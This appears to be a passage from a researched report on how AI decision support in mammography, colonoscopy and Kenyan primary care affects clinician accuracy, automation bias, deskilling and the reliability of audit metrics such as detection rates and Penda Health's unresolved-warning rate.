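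The evidence that test scores predict clinical performance is mixed. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in a report on a larger national comparison, note that an early regional study found a strong correlation for cancer detection. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, matched the test scores of 447 readers to three years of their clinical results. Readers with high detection rates in the clinic scored higher on the test than readers who found fewer cancers and recalled more women.

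The difference was statistically significant but small. The researchers reported an F statistic of 5.61, with 3 and 443 degrees of freedom, which allows a rough calculation of how much of the variation in test scores goes with a reader's quarter of the chart:

3 × 5.61 ÷ (3 × 5.61 + 443) ≈ 4%

The true link may be stronger, because the clinical results are noisy and sorting readers into four groups discards information. But a manager who saw only a reader's test score could not judge that reader's clinical performance with much confidence.

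*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found that test results were more closely linked with later improvement. Readers with high sensitivity on the test tended to increase their clinical detection rate more (a correlation of 0.69), but so did readers with low specificity. The readers who improved most may simply have been more willing to recall patients.

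Readers also know when they are taking a test. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a laboratory than in their own clinic. PERFORMS may therefore be better for comparing readers than for estimating how many cancers each one misses at work. And a test without AI output cannot show what a reader does when the AI is wrong.

### Wrong AI categories

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that range from normal to highly suggestive of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem trustworthy. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

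The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category, as *Augmentation or erosion?* reports.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience had little effect on radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct but a large effect when it was wrong, though even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. An audit of overall accuracy would mostly hide the effect of experience. If 5% of suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced group would be right about 77% of the time and the very experienced group about 80%, although the very experienced group would be more than twice as likely to resist a wrong suggestion.

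Each radiologist saw both correct and wrong suggestions, so differences between people cannot explain the drop. But the study compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so some of the gap may be due to correct suggestions helping. A wrong category also isn't always a missed cancer. A radiologist who chooses "suspicious" instead of "highly suggestive of malignancy" has made an error on this measure but would still send the woman for a biopsy.

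The percentages are therefore a poor guide to daily practice. As in the vignette trials, errors were unusually common and no patient was at risk, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The radiologists also had no second reader and only 50 cases to learn how far to trust the software. In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, Dratsch said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias, but the experiment did not vary accountability.

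*Automation bias in action*, a newer University of Nottingham study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, addresses some of these objections because it used commercial software and the software's own mistakes. It tested ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They first read without AI, then read with it six weeks later while cameras tracked their eyes. The 60 cases included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked.

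Readers' median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. A typical reader found ten of these 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. Readers also looked slightly less at these images. This was a small pilot study, and the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases. The readers came from a programme that audits everyone each year and requires them to take PERFORMS, but this evidently did not protect them from automation bias in this setting.

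Surprisingly, readers correctly dismissed more of the mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked when they used it (39%) than when they read alone (21%). The researchers suggest that readers may ignore false alarms, but the readers may still have been following the AI. In one normal case that AuntMinnie describes, the software gave its marks suspicion scores of only 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the woman when they read alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

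### Better results in a Swedish trial

Large-scale screening with AI has gone much better than these experiments might suggest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national screening programme that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI.

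The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains that the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
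|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the other figures come from epocrates, a medical reference service. In earlier results, screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*.

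The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on interval cancers, and it succeeded. News reports emphasized the 12% fall in these cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases instead of 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The increase in sensitivity is firmer evidence of a benefit, but it comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. Over two years, there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, so most of the additional cancers found at screening would not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm.

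### How both results can hold

MASAI measured how many cancers a whole screening system finds, while Dratsch and colleagues measured what readers do when the AI is wrong. A system can find more cancers overall even if its readers become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The change in sensitivity, compared with reading without AI, is:

(1 − m) × g − m × l

Here m is the share of cancers that the AI misses, g is the readers' gain in sensitivity on cancers it marks, and l is their loss on cancers it misses. If l is 32 points, as in the Nottingham study, and g is 8 points, an AI that misses 10% of cancers raises overall sensitivity by 4 points (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 32), and one that misses 30% lowers it by 4 points. With these values, the AI raises overall sensitivity as long as it misses fewer than 20% of cancers.

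Eye-tracking suggests why the gain and the loss might occur together. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested 12 radiologists with and without AI. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that with AI they distinguished cancers from normal cases slightly better overall and looked longer at the areas with lesions. AI marks help when they draw attention to the right place, but a cancer without a mark may then get less attention, as happened in Nottingham.

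MASAI's sorting rule also gave two readings to the cases the AI rated most likely to be cancer. A cancer that the AI underrated got only one reading, by a radiologist who might see no AI mark on it. Interval cancers did not rise overall, so any harm from this was probably no larger than the benefit elsewhere. But the overall rate cannot show how many of the 82 interval cancers a radiologist would have caught without AI.

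### What AI does to the audit

When AI sorts the cases, a reader's detection rate depends heavily on which cases they get. Suppose 90 of 10,000 women have cancer, and 70 of them are among the 1,000 women given the AI's highest score. Two equally good readers each find 90% of the cancers they see, but one reads only high-score cases and the other reads only the rest. The first would detect about 63 cancers per 1,000 women, and the second about 2.

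| | High-score cases | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Women with cancer | 70 | 20 |
| Cancers found | 63 | 18 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 63 | 2 |

The second reader's detection rate is below even the older US minimum of 2.5 per 1,000. In England, a reader with low detection and few recalls would be told to consider recalling more women, although hardly any of the women whose images they read have cancer. Real readers would probably get a mixture of cases, but small differences in that mixture would still change their detection rates. A reader with 20% high-score cases would find about 14 cancers per 1,000 women, while an equally good reader with 5% high-score cases would find about 5.

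Comparisons with the past become unreliable too. If AI raised detection by 29%, as in MASAI, an average English reader would go from detecting 9.0 cancers per 1,000 to 11.6 without becoming more skilled. If only some services used AI, readers elsewhere might look worse because the national average had risen.

Less reading also means less practice and less data. If a service cut its reading by 44% and kept the same staff, a reader with 5,000 cases a year would have 2,800, well under the English minimum. To keep each reader's volume up, the service would have to use fewer readers or screen more women.

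An English programme also discovers many of its readers' mistakes through double reading, because a discrepant cancer is found when someone else recommends recall. If MASAI's 44% reduction refers to the number of readings, each woman had an average of 1.12 readings instead of two, so only about 12% of women had a second reader. For the rest, no colleague could notice a cancer that the first reader missed. A reader's discrepant rate could therefore fall even if they missed just as many cancers as before.

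Replacing the second reader with AI would keep some of this check, but it would reveal only the cancers that the AI flags. The check is also weaker if the first reader sees the AI's output before deciding, because the two opinions are no longer independent. Hiding the output until the reader has decided would make the reader's rates easier to compare with past ones. Even then, readers might take less care because they know the AI will check the case. Elsheikh and colleagues suspected this of cytotechnologists when coworkers rescreened every slide.

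Programmes could partly correct for the mixture of cases. English standards already compare the number of invasive cancers a service finds with the number expected for the ages of the women it screens. A similar calculation for individual readers could use AI scores:

cancers the reader found ÷ cancers an average reader would find in cases with the same scores

Both readers in the example would get a ratio of 1, as they should if they are equally good. The programme would have to recalculate the expected numbers whenever the software changed. The ratio would also hide any automation bias that all readers share, because the expected number falls too when everyone misses the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked.

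To find shared mistakes, a programme could ask a second reader to check a random sample of low-score cases without seeing the AI's output. In the example, a sample of 900 such cases would contain only two cancers. A test like PERFORMS that included some wrong AI output would show readers many more errors for the same amount of reading, but they would still know they were being tested.

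## Colonoscopy, AI detection and the adenoma detection rate

Cancer is so rare in breast screening that a year's audit reveals little about one reader. Doctors who perform colonoscopies have something much more common to count. They pass a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspect the lining on a screen, mostly while withdrawing the tube. They look for polyps, which are small growths, and remove those that might be adenomas, a precancerous type. A laboratory then confirms what each one was. The adenoma detection rate is:

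colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer ÷ all the doctor's colonoscopies

A doctor who finds an adenoma in 70 of 200 patients has an adenoma detection rate of 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 42%. That is precise enough to identify a very poor performer within about a year.

The adenoma detection rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas a doctor finds, because nobody knows how many the doctor missed. Rex (2023), in *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy*, points out that doctors are aware only of the polyps they see, so a very poor performer can believe they are excellent. In a 1997 study that Rex describes, patients had two colonoscopies in a row. The first missed 24% of adenomas overall, and individual doctors' miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%. Repeating every colonoscopy would be impractical, so the detection rate relies on the assumption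 that doctors with similar patients should find adenomas about equally often. A low rate therefore suggests that a doctor is missing some.

### How the rate became a personal score

A US task force proposed the measure in 2002 with a target of 20%, before anyone had shown that it predicted cancer. The main evidence came from Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*. They used 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors at Kaiser Permanente, a health care organization in northern California, and counted the cancers patients developed six months to ten years later. The table divides the doctors into five groups by detection rate.

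| Doctor's detection rate | Later cancers per 10,000 patients per year | Risk relative to the lowest group, adjusted for patient differences |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% to 19.1% | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| 19.1% to 23.9% | 8.6 | 0.93 |
| 23.9% to 28.4% | 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 28.4% to 33.5% | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| 33.5% to 52.5% | 4.8 | 0.52 |

Each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer and a 5% lower risk of fatal cancer. Few measures of individual doctors are so clearly linked to patient outcomes.

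However, Corley and colleagues compared different doctors, and those with high detection rates may also have been better at other things, such as removing polyps completely. Studies of doctors whose rates improved are more useful for deciding whether to try to raise rates. In a Polish study reported by Healio (2025), improvement was associated with less cancer among patients of doctors who started below 26%, but not among patients of doctors who started higher. By contrast, Rex cites later Kaiser data in which cancer risk continued to fall as rates rose above 40%.

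US specialist societies raised the minimum adenoma detection rate to 25% in 2015 and to 35% in 2024, according to Healio's *New ACG, ASGE quality indicators for colonoscopy include 3 key updates* (2024). The new minimum covers patients aged 45 and over. It also counts colonoscopies done for symptoms or to follow up earlier polyps, according to the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG, 2024). The older definition counted only screening colonoscopies.

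### Raising the rate without better care

The adenoma detection rate counts a patient with one adenoma the same as a patient with five. Once doctors have found the first, they can't raise their rate by inspecting the rest of the bowel carefully, so they have less reason to do it. Doctors call this "one and done", and it is an example of the common problem of measured tasks displacing unmeasured ones. Payment can encourage it too, since US doctors generally earn a fee only for the first polyp they remove.

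There is little evidence that doctors stop early. Rex found only one clear instance in a very large literature, and those doctors did not know that anyone was measuring their detection rate, so they were probably responding to the payment rules. Researchers on a training programme also checked for the problem (Healio, 2015). Adenomas per patient rose from 0.72 to 0.87 among the trained doctors, whereas stopping early would have kept that number down.

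Still, a doctor can have a good detection rate and inspect poorly. Anderson, Rex and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Adenoma Per Colonoscopy Detection Rates*, studied 152 doctors in New Hampshire, 32 of whom met the 25% minimum but found fewer than 0.5 adenomas per colonoscopy. Patients of such doctors had a 65% higher risk of later cancer than patients of doctors who met both thresholds (95% confidence interval 6% to 156%). An earlier analysis of the same registry had found that doctors infrequently practised "one and done", looking less carefully after finding one adenoma, so most of these doctors may have missed the less obvious adenomas.

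Doctors could also manipulate the older screening-only rate by waiting until after a colonoscopy to record the reason for it. If a patient was due for screening but also had symptoms, the doctor could record screening if there was an adenoma and symptoms if there wasn't. Including both kinds of colonoscopy in the rate prevents this. But it also makes the rate depend more on the mix of patients, because doctors find adenomas more often in patients who have had them before.

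Other measures also have weaknesses. Counting every adenoma could encourage doctors to send each polyp to the laboratory in a separate bottle, which costs more. Counting all polyps would reward removing harmless ones. The societies also recommended in 2006 that doctors spend at least six minutes withdrawing the tube, after a study found that slower doctors had higher detection rates. Later studies did not consistently find that longer withdrawals improved detection, so the extra time seems to have been partly a sign of careful inspection rather than a cause of it.

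Even so, tracking can make doctors more careful. Rex reports that giving doctors feedback on their adenoma detection rates is enough to raise those rates. He also describes a study in which researchers filmed colonoscopies, first without the doctors knowing and then after telling them. The doctors generally knew how to examine the bowel well but did not always do so unless they knew they were being filmed.

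### What AI detection adds

Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* describes it as a continuous "second observer". The doctor decides whether to remove the growth or ignore the box. The software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows, such as one behind a fold, so the doctor still has to expose the whole lining.

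In an early trial by Wang and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 20.3% to 29.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*. In a second trial, which used repeated colonoscopies, AI cut the share of adenomas missed from 40.0% to 13.9%. Across pooled trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 20% in relative terms.

The gain has been less consistent in ordinary practice, but a large study by the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) found one. Dominitz and colleagues randomly chose which facilities would get the software and compared 42 that did with 97 that did not (GI & Hepatology News, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors at every starting level improved,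 including those whose rates were already above 65%.

Most of the additional adenomas found in trials are diminutive (5 mm or smaller). *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the benefit as smaller or inconsistent for advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope. The same is true of sessile serrated lesions, another precancerous type, which the detection rate doesn't count. Doctors also remove more harmless tissue. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase for hyperplastic polyps, which rarely matter, and an extra nine seconds per colonoscopy.

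The detection rate does not discourage those unnecessary removals. A doctor who removes a harmless polyp because of an AI box leaves their detection rate unchanged, and removing a real adenoma may raise it, whereas a mammogram reader who follows a false alarm raises their recall rate. A doctor who wants a high detection rate therefore has an incentive to accept any doubtful box, at least until they find the patient's first adenoma. In the VA study, however, doctors with AI did not remove noticeably more harmless tissue than doctors without it, so other motives may limit unnecessary removals.

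A doctor who is tracked on the adenoma detection rate has a reason to keep searching when the software has marked nothing, in case the software missed an adenoma. That reason disappears once the doctor has found one adenoma in the patient, because finding more doesn't raise the rate.

### Whether the new rate still predicts cancer

If Corley and colleagues' figure of 3% per point applied to AI, the VA's gain of 4.2 points would cut later cancers by about 12% (1 − 0.97^4.2). This assumes that a point gained with software lowers cancer risk as much as a point of difference between two doctors. A doctor with a naturally high rate probably exposes more of the bowel and finds more growths of every kind. AI may add mainly tiny adenomas, many of which would never have become cancer.

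Dominitz accepts that the effect on cancer is uncertain but thinks there is good reason to expect one, citing research in which AI also increased detection of advanced polyps. His own study had no data on polyp size and found no significant difference in cancers detected. No randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces colorectal cancer or deaths from it. Researchers needed years of follow-up to establish the older link between detection rates and cancer. They have not yet repeated that work with AI-assisted colonoscopies, so a detection rate of 40% with AI may not protect patients as well as the same rate without it.

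### Detection without AI at four Polish centres

AI might also change how well doctors work when it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

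The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The published counts allow a comparison of the centres.

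| Centre | Before AI | After AI, with the software off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

The adenoma detection rate fell at all four centres, and it fell most at the two that started highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this pattern could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the rate fell further at some centres than others, but it explains less well why it fell at all of them.

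A more serious problem is that the doctors' work changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, including those done with the software on. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. The doctors may also have hurried, like the cytotechnologists in Indianapolis who found fewer abnormal slides when they worked faster, but nobody can check this without records of withdrawal times.

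Another reason for caution is that the detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, although that difference was not statistically significant. If AI normally raises detection, something seems to have lowered rates both with and without it. The patients or the workload could have changed, or the doctors could have become less attentive even when the software was on. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

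If the doctors did get worse, they may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. A few months is a short time to forget a technique practised for decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without the software. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are consistent with a rise or fall of almost half.

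The study also raises doubts about earlier trials. In the later period, AI appears to have raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. A trial that compared only those two figures would have shown a gain from the software, even though doctors had found more before it arrived. This objection applies less to the VA result because its comparison facilities did not receive the software.

### A Norwegian study with a different result

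*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
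|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, but a smaller loss is still possible.

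The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without it. Attention might drop only while a doctor is used to having help, and then recover. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline limited to those. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time.

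### Separating the doctor from the software

A doctor's detection rate now depends on how often they use AI:

recorded rate = (1 − u) × rate without AI + u × rate with AI

Here u is the share of colonoscopies in which the software is on. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 32% of patients without AI and 40% with it. They fall short of the 35% minimum without AI but reach it by using AI in three of every eight colonoscopies. If they use it every time, their score rises to 40% and stays there even if their rate without AI falls to 26%.

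In the VA study, 55% of doctors who started with a detection rate below 40% reached that level at facilities with AI, compared with 20% at the others. So roughly 35 of every 100 low scorers given the software reached 40% because of it. A manager using the rate to find doctors who need training would miss these 35, and might not know whether their technique had improved.

There is a reasonable case for ignoring the distinction, because patients benefit from whatever the doctor and the software find together, and nobody subtracts the contribution of a better camera. Dominitz compares the software to a car's blind-spot indicator, which may make drivers dependent on it but may also prevent accidents. The doctor's own ability still matters if the software fails, if it misses a polyp that a more attentive doctor would have seen, or if the doctor moves to a clinic without it.

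Clinics could record whether AI was on during each colonoscopy and calculate separate detection rates with and without it. Even the VA researchers lacked this information for individual colonoscopies. Switching the software off on set dates, as the Polish centres did, would prevent doctors from choosing which patients to examine without it, but those patients might lose some benefit. Detecting a change in one doctor's rate would also take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI from the same doctor before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish study averaged 76 per doctor across both periods.

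Video may offer a quicker way to check a doctor's technique. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes software that assesses colonoscopy quality from footage. If such software can measure how thoroughly a doctor exposes and inspects the lining, a clinic could notice declining technique even when detection software keeps the adenoma detection rate high. Researchers would still need to test whether patients of doctors with better video scores develop fewer cancers.

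## Penda Health's tracking of unresolved AI warnings

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tracked how often its clinicians left a warning from an AI tool unresolved. This is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate, which counts growths that a laboratory confirms. Penda's managers had seen clinicians ignore sound warnings and wanted them to pay more attention. Paying more attention to the warnings helps patients if the warnings are usually right and clinicians still reject the wrong ones.

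### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a supervised internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI language model to comment on the patient's record. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that they did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, and warns that overconfident clinicians may not ask for advice.

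A new version in January 2025 checked visits automatically. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain that the record system calls the model, GPT-4o, whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
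- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore.
- Red means a serious safety concern and appears as a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

The software therefore checks the clinician's decision, and the clinician then has to judge whether the criticism is right. One visit in the study went as follows:

1. A mother brought in a child of two and a half who had vomited four times. The clinician noted an inflamed throat and no fever.
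2. A test for streptococcus, a common cause of throat infections, was negative. A blood count showed anaemia with unusually small red cells.
3. The clinician entered acute bacterial tonsillitis as the only diagnosis.
4. AI Consult showed a red warning that the diagnosis did not address the anaemia, and suggested looking for a cause such as iron deficiency.
5. The clinician added vomiting and iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

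The warning identified a real omission, but a clinician can evidently resolve a warning without establishing the right answer. The clinician kept the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis despite the negative test, and the published warning did not flag that diagnosis. The final record in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) includes a low score on a checklist for strep throat. It contains no iron test, although iron deficiency is a likely cause of anaemia in a toddler.

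### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The software also checked the other clinicians' records but did not show them the results (shadow mode). The analysis covered 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their figures for the two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579. OpenAI lists 20,859 visits for the AI Consult group, which fits the total, so 20,589 probably has two digits swapped.

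A panel of 108 physicians rated 5,666 randomly selected visits from the written record, without knowing about AI Consult or the study. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table shows results from 1 March onwards, with error rates calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

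| | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement of 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings are therefore unreliable for any one visit, but the disagreement should not favour either group of clinicians, because the physicians didn't know who had the tool.

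Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda.

### What Penda measured and rewarded

In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left only slightly fewer unresolved than clinicians who couldn't. Penda reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound and began a campaign in March. Its main measure was the "left in red" rate:

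visits in which the last check in any category was red ÷ all visits

Penda told each clinician with AI Consult their rate of unresolved warnings and where they ranked, by tenths, among their colleagues. Many were surprised by their position. Colleagues chosen as "peer champions" coached them weekly, and managers recognized clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. Korom and colleagues mention no bonus for a low rate and no reward for rejecting a wrong warning. An unresolved warning, like an overridden drug alert, could result from a careless clinician or bad advice, and the rate doesn't distinguish between them.

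The rate of unresolved warnings started at 35% to 40% in both groups. It fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among those without it. At the tenth percentile of clinicians, the rate fell from 20% to 0%. Among clinicians with the highest rates, it rose again towards the end, so the campaign seems to have worked least well on clinicians who ignored the most warnings.

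It is unclear how much of this was due to tracking. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, and it introduced the coaching, the personal scores and the recognition together. No group received the warnings without the campaign.

The evidence that the campaign reduced errors is weaker than the evidence that it reduced the rate of unresolved warnings. AI Consult's reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% in the first month to 16% afterwards, and its reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. But the confidence intervals are wide, and a rough calculation from them suggests that only the change for history-taking errors, from a 17% reduction to 32%, was larger than chance would easily explain, and only slightly. The effect on errors in ordering tests became slightly smaller.

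### Better care, deference or better-looking records

A clinician can lower their rate by resolving more warnings or by triggering fewer of them:

left-in-red rate ≈ share of visits that start red × share of those that stay red

A visit starts red if the first check in any category is red. The share of visits that started red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. In the AI Consult group, the share of those visits that stayed red fell from an estimated 83% to 57%. About two thirds of the improvement came from resolving warnings and one third from triggering fewer. These estimates are imprecise because a later check can turn red in a visit that did not start red.

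The physicians' ratings are the best evidence that care improved. They also show how closely the final colour matched the physicians' judgement.

| Final colour in that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

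Errors in diagnosis and treatment were much more common in visits left in red, so a falling left-in-red rate probably reflects some improvement in care. However, the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left in red for diagnosis, and they found a diagnostic error in a fifth of the green visits. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to errors. The left-in-red rate halved, while diagnostic errors fell by only 16% and treatment errors by only 13%, so a manager who looked only at the rate would have overestimated the improvement.

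Measuring deference requires knowing which warnings were wrong and how clinicians responded to them. The 2025 study offers only indirect evidence. A clinician who defers to bad advice might order a needless test or add a wrong diagnosis. Physicians found unjustified tests in 15.8% of visits with AI Consult and 13.9% without it, and wrong additional diagnoses in 12.8% of visits with it and 12.0% without. Both differences could be due to chance.

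*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying results for the older, on-request version. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 visits. 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out about 42% of the harmful advice, which is a rough catch rate. Clinicians were not simply accepting everything, because they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. Some may have planned the harmful step before they asked for advice, in which case the software did not cause it.

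Penda's earlier audit of 100 outputs found none harmful. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as in the later study, an audit of that size would almost always find at least one. The reviewers probably used different standards, or the tool changed in between. Either way, someone outside Penda needed to check its judgement that the red warnings were sound.

The third possibility is that clinicians learned to write records that avoided warnings. AI Consult's warnings and the physicians' ratings of the visits were both based only on the record, so a clinician who described an examination they had not done could avoid a warning and get a better rating. History-taking, the category that depends most on what the clinician writes down, improved the most, and notes were about 100 characters longer with AI Consult.

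Korom and colleagues raise a related concern, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% in two language models' ratings of the visits, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Clinicians may have learned what language models rate highly. But the physicians' inconsistent ratings could also have made a real improvement look smaller.

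Other results suggest that clinicians changed more than the wording of their notes. Inappropriate medication fell from 59.4% to 52.3% of visits. In one case, a clinician removed an unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea after a red warning. Visits with AI Consult also lasted longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits the tool with helping to find an infant's heart defect, which required listening to the child's chest.

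Even a corrected prescription doesn't always mean better care. Some clinicians used to write up visits after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and Penda coached them to do it during the visit. A clinician who still wrote up visits late could clear a warning by deleting a drug the patient had already received. Observing a sample of visits, or sending actors as patients, would show how often the record differed from the care given.

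### The follow-up trial

A randomized trial began at Penda four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports results for 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

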